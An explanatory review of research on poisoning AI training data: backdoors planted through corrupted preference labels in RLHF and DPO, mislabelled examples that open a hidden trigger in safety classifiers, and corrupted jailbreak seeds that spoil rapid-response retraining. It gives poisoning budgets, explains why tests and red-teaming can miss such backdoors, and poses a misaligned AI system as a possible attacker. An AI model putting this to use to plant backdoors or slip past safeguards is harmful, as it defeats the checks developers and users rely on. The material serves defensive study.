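For the second stage, Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, which rewarded high-scoring answers and penalised the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. They trained on the prompts from the preference data, including those with the trigger. Afterwards, they gave the chatbots 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to measure how harmful the answers were.

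The backdoor appeared only when they poisoned at least 5% of the pairs, and it was stronger at 10%. Five percent is about 2,100 pairs, ten times the number that had reversed the reward model's preferences. The threshold was the same for both model sizes. Once the backdoor worked, it extended to harmful topics not in the training prompts. The chatbots' answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before.

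The attacker has much less control in the second stage. In the first, the false labels are attached to harmful answers that already exist. In the second, the chatbot writes the answers, and the reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot happens to produce one. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 200, a single pass through the data produces about one harmful answer to reward with 212 triggered prompts, and about ten with 2,100. More poison also widens the gap between the reward model's scores for harmful and safe answers, so each harmful answer gets a larger reward. Rando and Tramèr suggest another possible reason for the resistance to poisoning: the annotators of this dataset often disagreed, and a training method that copes with honest disagreement may also cope with some malicious labels.

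The 5% threshold varies with the number of PPO passes and the topics of the poisoned prompts. When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two passes through the data, 3% was enough, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and one pass. Three percent was also enough when all the poisoned prompts were about murder, but the resulting backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on newer models, Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same preference data but poisoned the fine-tuning examples and the preference pairs separately. Poisoning only the preference pairs had almost no effect on the chatbot after PPO, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

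Poisoning the fine-tuning examples alone also failed to create a lasting backdoor. Corrupting 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning set (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but PPO with a clean reward model then brought that rate close to zero. With both attacks combined, the backdoor survived in the larger models but not in Qwen3 1.7B.

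These results support the explanation that harmful answers are too rare to reward. Poisoned fine-tuning makes the chatbot write harmful answers when the trigger appears, and the poisoned reward model then keeps rewarding them. The results also cast some doubt on the original 5% figure. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data for simplicity. They state that the attack works without this, but Sanderson's results suggest that an attacker who can corrupt only the reward model's labels would often need to corrupt more than 5% of them.

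The poisoned data in the two stages also had to share a trigger. Sanderson and colleagues tested two independent attackers who used different triggers. After PPO, the fine-tuning attacker's trigger had no measurable effect on Llama-3 8B, and the other attacker's trigger had very little. The combined attack is therefore mainly dangerous when one person's data enters both stages, which can easily happen if a developer fine-tunes on the preferred answers from the same pairs that train the reward model.

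### Attacks on things the chatbot already does

A backdoor for harmful requests must produce behaviour that a safe chatbot almost never shows, but some attackers may only want to make a common behaviour more frequent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a chatbot's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. Their method, RankPoison, only reverses the ranking of existing answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead injected new preference pairs to make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen company, organisation or group. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, reversed selected labels to raise or lower the score of one target answer.

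| Attack | What the attacker can do | Model | Corrupted pairs | Effect on the reward model | Effect on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | See all pairs and reverse labels | LLaMA-7B | 5% of about 330,000 | Scored the longer answer higher in 50% of pairs, up from 42% | Average answer of 86 tokens, up from 63 |
| Praise or criticism | Add pairs with new answers | FLAN-T5, with a 3B reward model and an 11B chatbot | 1% or 4.6% | Scored the attacker's answer above the original preferred one in 80% to 95% of pairs | Succeeded in 18 of 24 cases |
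| Promoting one answer | See all pairs and reverse labels | LLaMA-7B | 0.3% of about 30,000 (reward model); 1% (chatbot) | 100% success | 93% success |

RankPoison barely changed the reward model, which went from slightly favouring shorter answers to favouring neither short nor long ones. The chatbot's answers still grew by 36% on average. By contrast, Rando and Tramèr's chatbots stayed safe under reward models that strongly favoured harmful answers. The results probably differ because a chatbot's answers always vary in length, so PPO had longer ones to reward from the first step.

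Wang and colleagues' attack, RankPoison, reversed labels on pairs in which annotators had preferred a much shorter answer. Random reversals among pairs with a shorter preferred answer were less effective at lengthening the model's answers, which averaged 74 tokens. Because all the labels were about harmlessness, the reversals also made the model less safe. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random reversals. In another test, the team reversed 5% of the labels to favour exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the chatbot's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

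RankPoison can also plant a backdoor without editing any text, by using a word already common in prompts as the trigger. When a question contained the word, the poisoned chatbot's answer was longer than the clean chatbot's 70% of the time. Without the word, it was still longer 54% of the time, so the backdoor also affected answers to ordinary questions.

RankPoison searches the whole dataset for the best labels to reverse, which an ordinary annotator couldn't do. An operator of a training platform could, and *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that reverses labels on a chosen topic. An attacker with that access could also use Kusaka and colleagues' method to reverse fewer labels.

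Baumgärtner's team tried to make models mention six targets, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees, favourably or unfavourably, using two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the rate of desired mentions rose over three rounds of best-of-N training and reached at least 10%. With HH-RLHF, the rate of favourable mentions reached at least 95% for all six targets, even though most test prompts were unrelated to the targets. Unfavourable mentions were harder to induce. In five of the six failed attacks, the final rate was 3% or less.

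Every attack succeeded when the chatbot was already producing the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the first round. The arithmetic of best-of-N makes this plausible. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing the mention, at least one of 32 sampled answers will contain it for 81% of prompts. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 3%, and the reward model will rarely have such an answer to select. With one exception, attacks also succeeded only when the reward model ranked the attacker's answers above the original preferred ones at least 82.8% of the time.

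As in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the poisoned answers also went into the fine-tuning data. To test the effect of a clean reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues had one choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers. It rarely picked answers with the desired mention unless most of the candidates contained it. The team didn't retrain the chatbot on these choices, so the test only approximates training with a clean reward model. They recommend that developers take the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources. Sanderson's later results support this, since neither kind of poison worked on its own with PPO.

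Wu and colleagues needed the fewest labels, reversing about 90 (0.3% of the dataset) to promote the answer that a clean reward model had ranked lowest. Their attack reverses pairs in which the losing answer resembles the target. It works so well on this dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, because the prompts and answers cover a limited range and many of the answers are identical. The same kinds of attack did much worse on two of three simulated robots, where the success rate was only just over 50% with 10% of the labels reversed.

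After PPO, the chatbot chose a randomly selected target answer 93% of the time when 1% of the labels were reversed, and 99% of the time when 5% were. A clean chatbot chose it less than 1% of the time. This result is less consistent with the idea that the second stage needs examples of the target behavior to reward, unless answers similar to the target were common. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. Making a chatbot give one particular answer is also a narrower goal than making it comply with harmful requests in general.

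### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the pairs in a single stage. It calculates a score for each answer from the chatbot's own probabilities:

score = β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the chatbot now assigns to the answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and β is a setting the developer chooses. DPO puts the two scores for a pair into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot to fit the labels. A reversed label on a triggered prompt trains the chatbot directly towards the harmful answer in that pair. DPO doesn't require the chatbot to write that answer first, a requirement that seems to have protected Rando and Tramèr's chatbots.

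Sanderson and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of DPO and PPO, using both on the same preference data. With DPO, poisoned pairs alone made Qwen3 1.7B comply with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and with 100% at a rate of 2%. With PPO, the success rate stayed near zero at a poisoning rate of 5%.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data as well reduced the number of corrupted examples the DPO attack needed. Corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs was enough for a 100% success rate. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a total budget of 1.5%, but the two percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The split attack needed about 450 corrupted examples, while corrupting 1.5% of the preference pairs alone took about 640 and worked slightly less well.

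Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found a smaller difference between DPO and PPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025). They attacked DPO on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using the same 42,537 pairs. When they chose pairs at random, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of them, about the same share as Rando and Tramèr had needed with PPO.

DPO was much more vulnerable when the attacker selected which pairs to poison instead of choosing them at random. The attacker trained a copy of the chatbot on clean data, then poisoned the pairs to which the copy gave the highest DPO scores. GPT-4 rated how harmful the poisoned chatbot's answers were, from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 was rated 3.42 with 212 selected pairs and 2.26 with 212 random pairs. It took about 1,700 random pairs, roughly eight times as many, to reach a similar rating of 3.43.

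That advantage depended on long training. After two passes, the 212 selected pairs led to a rating of 2.09 and the random ones to 1.99. Attacks were also stronger when β was low, because the chatbot could then move further from its starting point.

Rando and Tramèr gained little from choosing which pairs to corrupt when they used PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect this is because, in PPO, each pair affects the final model only through a separate reward model. Their own attack requires the data and a good copy of the target model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who chose pairs using the wrong model could therefore lose most of the benefit.

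Without a trigger, DPO was far harder to corrupt because the false labels had to outweigh correct ones on similar requests. Even an attacker who selected which pairs to corrupt had to reverse about 25% of the labels, or more than 10,000, to match the effect of reversing 50% at random.

Attacks on DPO don't always succeed either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs and trained for one pass. The attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model, even though both models had learned the false labels and favoured the attacker's answer over the alternative on about 99% of the poisoned pairs.

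A chatbot can learn to prefer the attacker's answer without becoming more likely to write it, because DPO rewards only the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the attacker's answer less likely by a factor of e⁵ (about 150) and the other answer less likely by a factor of e²⁵. The scores are then −0.5 and −2.5, and the gap of 2 gives an 88% preference for the attacker's answer, even though the chatbot is now less likely to write it. Sanderson's attacks succeeded with a fifth as much poison, so other features of the model, the data or the training must matter a great deal.

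### Model size and the poisoned share

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 21 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, training each with DPO and poisoning only the preference pairs. In one test, they altered 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset so that the model would mention a chosen name or topic (the target) in response to a trigger. They measured how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did, and averaged this over four targets.

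| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 37 points (4B) | 82 points (14B) |
| Llama-2 | 67 points (7B) | 12 points (13B) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2.3 points (6B) | 0.7 points (9B) |

Larger models were more vulnerable in one family and less vulnerable in another. In the version of the benchmark published in 2025, Fu and colleagues concluded that greater size doesn't always protect a model and that its effect differs between families. Rando and Tramèr had found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A developer can't assume that a larger model will be safer, or infer its vulnerability from a smaller model in the same family.

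Results also varied widely within a single model. The attack raised the rate at which Llama-3 8B mentioned Trump by 86 percentage points, but raised the rate for Tesla by only 6. A model that resists one planted behaviour may still be vulnerable to another.

The benchmark also includes attacks that poison 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset to target qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Fu and colleagues found that the strength of the attack grew smoothly with the poisoned share, in a log-linear relationship (a straight line when one of the two is plotted on a logarithmic scale). Rando and Tramèr's backdoor had appeared more abruptly, between 4% and 5%, perhaps because PPO has to sample enough harmful answers before it can reinforce them.

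Some of the backdoors in PoisonBench also responded to triggers that were not in the poisoned data, but the fine-tuning backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues rarely responded to a similar but incorrect trigger. *GREAT* (2025) studies backdoors designed to respond to unseen triggers, with emotional language as the trigger instead of one fixed phrase. A developer who searches the training data for a single repeated phrase could miss such a backdoor.

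### Do the results apply to current systems?

These experiments used public datasets and open models with at most 14 billion parameters. In Sanderson's replication, the second stage also resisted poisoning in models newer than Llama 2, but the largest models tested had 8 billion parameters. None of these studies poisoned the preference data of a leading commercial chatbot, so any figure for such a system is an extrapolation.

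The biggest uncertainty is whether an attacker needs to corrupt a certain share of the preference pairs or a certain number. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan's team and Sanderson's team all used the same part of HH-RLHF, where 5% of the pairs is 2,100, so their results can't settle the question. If a company had a million pairs, the attacker would need to corrupt 50,000 if the share matters, but only 2,100 (0.2%) if the number does. Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size, but they poisoned pretraining and fine-tuning data, not preference pairs.

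Rando and Tramèr's test with two PPO passes is weak evidence that the share of poisoned data matters more than the amount. At 3% poison, the chatbot was trained on triggered prompts about 2,550 times over two passes, compared with 2,100 times at 5% over one pass, yet the backdoor was weaker. But repeating a prompt isn't the same as adding a new one, and the second pass also repeated all the clean prompts. A better test would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed while adding clean ones.

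How a developer organises training could matter as much as model size. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the same prompts would appear in both stages of training and that nobody would check the labels. If the developer takes new prompts from another source for the second stage, reinforcement learning, the attacker's trigger is unlikely to appear there. The answers in their experiments also came from older models, so an attacker who could label the target model's own answers during training might do better or worse.

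Rando and Tramèr thought that corrupting 5% of the labels might be impractical, but that depends on how many people supply the labels. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 annotators labelled the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs. If each annotator labelled an equal share, four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of the dataset.

Some newer training methods don't use preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Sanderson and colleagues discuss, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and a fixed rule scores them. This works well for a maths problem with a known answer, but no simple rule can decide whether an explanation of a pathogen reveals too much. For such cases, developers still need human judgement or a model that imitates it. Clean rewards also don't remove the risk from earlier training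 stages. Lai, Carlini and colleagues planted a behaviour in a model, and ordinary reinforcement learning later revived it.

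## Can a few mislabelled examples plant a hidden exception in a safety classifier?

In experiments, 32 harmful queries labelled harmless were enough to plant a nearly perfect backdoor in a classifier for biological harm, whether it trained on 8,000 examples or 33,000. Safety classifiers also lack the second training stage that often protected chatbots from corrupted preference labels.

### From written rules to labelled examples

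The experiments concern constitutional classifiers, the kind Anthropic uses to block help with weapons. The constitution is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model without safety training write queries for each category in the constitution, then write harmful and harmless answers to them. The instruction that produced each text in effect supplies its label, so nobody has to label the training examples one by one. Another model removed accidental refusals, and the team translated and rephrased the examples to add variety. They also mixed in ordinary harmless material, and found the rules about permitted content essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

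Anthropic reports that 86% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded when the chatbot had only its own training to stop them, and that adding the first-generation classifier cut this to 4.4%. A secret way past the classifier would therefore be very useful to an attacker.

### Thirty-two examples

Bowers and colleagues, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, published their poisoning study in April 2026. In their scenario, an insider or a misaligned AI system plants a backdoor by editing the classifier's training data. An insider could also hide an exception in the code around the classifier, but Bowers and colleagues think false labels may be easier to slip past coworkers, because they are subtle and a company may have no standard process for reviewing them.

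The team fine-tuned the open language model Qwen3 8B on data from a pipeline that extracts individual rules from a constitution and has a language model write dangerous and harmless queries for each one. The queries vary in tone, in the speaker's expertise and in the information requested. Some harmless ones use pathogen names and laboratory vocabulary, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat technical language as a sign of bad intent.

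The team added 0, 8, 16 or 32 harmful queries to training sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 queries. Each added query contained the trigger and carried the label "harmless". They ran three trials of each combination, choosing the poisoned examples at random each time. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger got nearly 100% of harmful queries past the classifier at every training set size. Those 32 examples are 0.4% of the smallest set and 0.1% of the largest.

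Bowers and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs roughly the same number of examples whatever the size of the training set, as Souly and colleagues had found for chatbots. Their evidence is weaker than Souly's, because their largest training set was only four times the size of the smallest, compared with a hundred times in Souly's fine-tuning experiments. They also did not test any number of examples between 16 and 32, so the true minimum may be lower than 32.

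They then ran a similar test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a dataset for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. This setup is close to a real deployment, because the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe also contains a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier let through 67 of 100 harmful inputs that contained the trigger and were of a kind not found in its training data. With 128, it let through all 100.

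The team trained only one model for each amount of poison, so part of the gap between 67 and 100 could be due to chance. The training data also differed in several ways from the data in the Qwen experiments, so the results don't show that a more capable classifier takes more poison to corrupt.

Even a 67% success rate would be very useful to an attacker, who could reword a blocked query and try again. When Sharma and colleagues tested an early prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on the great majority of queries in a domain. Nobody found one, despite a reward of up to $15,000. An insider with a working trigger would already have something close to a universal jailbreak for the classifier, though the chatbot behind it might still refuse.

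*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an independent check. It is a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. Some are language models that act as safety classifiers and answer "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows how often each model labelled harmful prompts safe with its strongest backdoor of this kind.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
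|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8% | 96% |

The poisoning rates, usually 10%, were much higher than in Bowers's study, but the training sets were small, so by the paper's description 10% was roughly 70 to 110 poisoned examples. With that many examples, the failure in Llama-3.1-8B is more interesting, since the same model was the easiest of the six to backdoor into answering harmful requests. The figure of 32 clearly does not hold for every model.

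### Why a larger training set gave no protection

A toy model shows how the poisoned count can matter while the poisoning rate doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives a query a points for harmful content and adds b points if the trigger is present. It flags anything that scores above 0.5. The training set has N harmful queries with the correct label, 1, and m harmful queries with the trigger and the false label 0. Training picks the a and b that minimise

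N(a − 1)² + m(a + b)² + 20(a² + b²)

The last term is a penalty on large weights, with its strength of 20 chosen for illustration. Setting the slope with respect to b to zero gives b = −ma/(m + 20), so a harmful query with the trigger scores

a + b = 20a / (m + 20)

With thousands of correct examples, a is almost 1, and N has almost no effect on the result. The triggered query scores 0.71 with 8 poisoned examples, 0.56 with 16 and 0.38 with 32. Only the last is low enough to pass, and that remains true if N doubles or quadruples. None of the correct examples contains the trigger, so only the penalty limits b. If the penalty grew in proportion to the dataset, so would the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

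Adding correctly labelled data may even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new pictures of those last four digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

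Clarke and colleagues propose that either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 could explain the label 7 in the original data, and that the clean pictures ruled out the shapes. A safety classifier's training set contains many correctly labelled harmful queries without the trigger, which would supply the same contrast. Nobody has tested this in a safety classifier, so it is only a plausible explanation of Bowers's result. If it is right, a developer who checks a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone might find nothing wrong with it.

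### Damage to similar inputs

A backdoor can also weaken a classifier against attacks that only partly resemble the trigger, if they were already close to the safety boundary. If the trigger in the toy model has two halves with separate weights, training with 32 poisoned examples gives each half a weight of about −0.38. A blatantly harmful query containing one half then scores 0.62 instead of 1, so the classifier still flags it, but a disguised query containing one half scores 0.42 instead of 0.8 and passes.

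Bowers and colleagues saw much the same pattern. Their backdoored classifiers were not clearly worse at catching unmodified harmful queries, but they missed more when the queries were surrounded by text meant to persuade the classifier not to flag them. This is probably because the trigger itself read like an instruction of this sort.

Backdoors in chatbots show similar spill-over, since part of a trigger can be enough to set them off. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested models with randomly chosen pieces of their triggers. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single trigger token set off the backdoor about half the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more of the five tokens often did so, while Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to set off.

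A backdoor can also respond to words that are similar to its trigger in meaning as well as wording. Hughes and colleagues tied one backdoor to various names for one politician, and the names of two other American politicians set it off up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger worked. In the poisoned models, harmful prompts with a trigger produced activations close to those of harmless prompts. If a backdoor works by moving a prompt into the harmless region, it's not surprising that several words can do this.

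### What testing can miss

Testers can notice this spill-over. Without it, they would find the exception only by trying the trigger itself, which ordinary accuracy tests are very unlikely to contain. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier and checks it on a sample of typical applications. The bank can learn from the sample that the classifier is accurate on average, but it learns little about how the classifier handles inputs that almost never occur.

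Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a much stronger result using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest supplier can build a classifier that changes its verdict only when the input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible number of queries will find an input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof covers attackers who build the model, and they have much more power than attackers who can only edit labels. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would leave detectable traces.

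Constitutional classifiers are tested harder than the bank's, because people attack them on purpose. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on Cunningham and colleagues' production system over some 1,700 hours. A trigger made of ten random letters could take about 141 trillion forms, so that many attempts would have practically no chance of finding it by luck, though they might still find the weakened area around it.

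A moderate loss of robustness would be hard to see in red-teaming results, though. Those 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk vulnerability. If poisoning doubled the rate, testers would expect to find two, but they would find two or more about a quarter of the time even if the rate hadn't changed. Fixed collections of old attacks are more sensitive. Cunningham's has about 7,000 exchanges, enough to make a doubling from 1.4% to 2.8% obvious, but only if some of its attacks resemble the trigger.

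In some of Bowers's experiments, the loss of robustness was small enough that the researchers think testers would probably have missed it. But they measured the loss with fixed sets of attacks, whereas human red-teamers adapt and could have pursued a style of argument that they noticed worked unusually well. The study also tested only one trigger phrase, and a nonsense phrase might cause a different amount of damage in different places.

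Simple automated tests can catch some backdoors. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to harmful prompts and recorded which ones changed a model's behaviour. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe". The classifier had looked almost perfect without the trigger, labelling only 1% of harmful prompts safe, but adding almost any token would have exposed the problem. In the OLMo-3-7B classifier, the real trigger ranked only 23rd. The researchers had also included the planted trigger among the candidates, which a real tester couldn't do. Trying every token is feasible for a one-token trigger, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable for a phrase.

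Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid having to guess the trigger by getting a poisoned model to repeat pieces of its training data, then searching those pieces for it. Their scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It was built for models that write text, so it may have nothing to search when a classifier returns only a score.

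### Other layers and access to the data

The backdoored classifiers in Bowers's study worked alone, whereas production systems have several layers. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small classifier called a probe reads the chatbot's internal activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The final score weights the probe's output at 0.55 and the larger classifier's at 0.45. The probe might therefore still catch an attacker who had corrupted only the larger classifier.

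How much this helps depends on where the probe's labels come from. In their published experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the same synthetic exchanges as the larger classifiers, but replaced the original labels with scores from another classifier. That classifier could have corrected an attacker's false labels if it had been trained on clean data, but would probably have passed on the backdoor if it had been trained on the poisoned set. They found that the original labels worked about as well, so a developer has no obvious performance reason to use scores from a classifier trained on clean data instead.

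Bowers and colleagues advise companies to restrict internal access to the fine-tuning data. They did not test whether an automated review of the whole dataset, or a review of every change to it, would have caught the false labels. A random spot check could easily miss 32 false labels. Restricting staff access also doesn't prevent attacks on the pipeline that writes the training examples, which is how Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, got poisoned examples into a classifier's training set.

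## What changes when a few examples are multiplied into a training set?

A developer who expands a few caught attacks into a large training set also multiplies anything an attacker has hidden in them. In experiments, 18 corrupted attacks were enough to supply about 1% of a safety classifier's 6,000 training examples. The attacker never touched the training files or the labels. Depending on the design, the resulting classifier blocked almost every legal question or passed almost every harmful query that contained a trigger.

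### From one caught attack to a thousand variants

The method that makes this possible is called rapid response. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Rapid Response* because attackers had publicly broken many new jailbreak defences within hours of their release. The developer watches for jailbreaks that succeed and quickly retrains the classifier, instead of trying to build one that withstands every jailbreak.

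Each newly caught jailbreak becomes a seed example. A language model reads the seed, summarises its strategy and writes new attacks in the same style, aimed at other harmful requests. The developer labels all these variants unsafe, mixes them with harmless queries and retrains the classifier on the result.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots, each guarded by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. They generated 1,000 variants per strategy. With a single seed for each strategy, retraining cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of modified versions, such as the same trick with a different code, by 93.6%. The classifier refused hardly any more harmless queries than before.

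Much of the drop in successful attacks came from the variety of the training examples. When the team filled the training set with copies of the seeds, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 different variants per strategy in a set of the same size, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. The choice of language model used to write the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and the decline was not steady. Peng and colleagues also cautioned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

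### Use in deployed safeguards

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, commits the company to rapid response, with the goal of reinforcing the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. It describes training on machine-written variants as one way to do this.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on variants of the older half. The success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deployment could add days. The classifier also flagged 21.5% of harmless questions in a set on advanced biology, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected extra harmless biology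 examples to fix this.

Some of the seeds can come from outsiders. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes paying outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards. The hackers use accounts that let the company monitor their attempts and train on them. On average, more than 100 people took part each month. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as well. Anthropic has documented that text written by outsiders can enter training, but it is unclear how many of these submissions become seeds.

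### What 18 seeds add up to

Huang and colleagues rebuilt the method from public parts, so they attacked a reconstruction and not Anthropic's production system. They had 300 seeds from each of three jailbreak methods. A language model turned each group of 300 into 1,000 variants, or about 3.33 per seed, which gave 3,000 unsafe examples. Another 3,000 harmless queries from WildChat completed the training set. The poisoning rate is then

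(corrupted seeds × variants per seed) / training examples = (18 × 3.33) / 6,000 = 1%

The pipeline used each seed three or four times, so 18 seeds produced between 54 and 72 variants. At most that many were poisoned, because a corrupted seed didn't always mislead the model that wrote the variants.

Without the variants, the 18 seeds would have made up just under 0.5% of 3,900 examples. Expansion roughly doubled the attacker's share of the training set and more than tripled the number of attacker examples. The number may matter more than the share, given that Bowers and colleagues needed only 32 examples to backdoor a classifier, whatever the size of its training set.

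The fewer seeds a developer has, the more influence each one has on the training set. In Peng's test with one seed per strategy, each seed produced 1,000 variants, so one corrupted seed could supply up to a sixth of a 6,000-example training set. Huang and colleagues write that a single input can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, which would be true of a pipeline like Peng's but not of their own. The danger is greatest when a developer is responding to a new attack, because it has few clean seeds to dilute a corrupted one and the most reason to hurry.

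The attacker in this study could submit jailbreaks but could not alter labels or harmless data. False labels still arose because the pipeline labels a variant unsafe based on its seed. If a seed causes the writing model to produce an ordinary question, that question enters the training set marked unsafe.

Corrupted seeds can pass a check that each seed is a real attack. When Huang and colleagues had a language model judge the seeds, it rated 97% of the corrupted ones harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones. The corrupted seeds were working jailbreaks that also spoiled the training set generated from them.

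### Making a classifier block harmless requests

Huang and colleagues targeted Llama Guard 4, a newer Meta classifier with 12 billion parameters, and used Google's Gemini models to write the variants. They first tried to create false positives on one narrow kind of harmless request. The table gives results at a poisoning rate of 1%. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data.

| Requests the attack aimed at | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged among other requests |
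|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0% to 23%, depending on the format |
| Questions in JSON | 100% | 0.1% to 8%, depending on the format |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0% to 2%, depending on the format |
| One academic subject (average of five attacks) | 77.8% | 4.7% on other subjects |
| Queries that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of queries that mention Claude |

A classifier trained on clean seeds flagged almost none of the questions in any format. The corrupted classifiers had learned to react to the format rather than to particular questions. The attack on multiple-choice questions used one public set of exam questions, but the corrupted classifier also flagged every multiple-choice question in a second, harder set.

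Results varied more across subjects. The classifier wrongly flagged 98% of questions on professional law and 96% on econometrics, but 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. The attack on econometrics also made the classifier wrongly flag questions in other quantitative subjects, probably because they share concepts and vocabulary with econometrics.

The evidence for a general attack on everyday queries is less consistent. Huang and colleagues' headline figure is up to 88% false positives with 1% of the data poisoned, but the rate was 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned in their comparison across four collections of harmless queries. Either rate would make the classifier unusable, since the clean version flagged between 0.8% and 3.2%.

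*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described earlier attacks of this kind, which used safeguards' false positives to deny service to legitimate users, through either specially written prompts or poisoned fine-tuning. Rapid response gives an outsider a way to poison the fine-tuning data. A company could try to make a chatbot refuse questions about a rival's product. Someone who wanted to weaken the safeguard could instead cause so many refusals that the developer raised the threshold for refusing.

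Developers would easily notice a broad attack because they already measure refusals on ordinary conversations, but those measurements might not reveal a narrow one. Classifiers that Huang and colleagues had corrupted to block queries about one AI product flagged fewer than 1% of general WildChat queries. Measuring false positives separately by subject and format would expose most of the attacks in the table, provided the developer included the right subjects.

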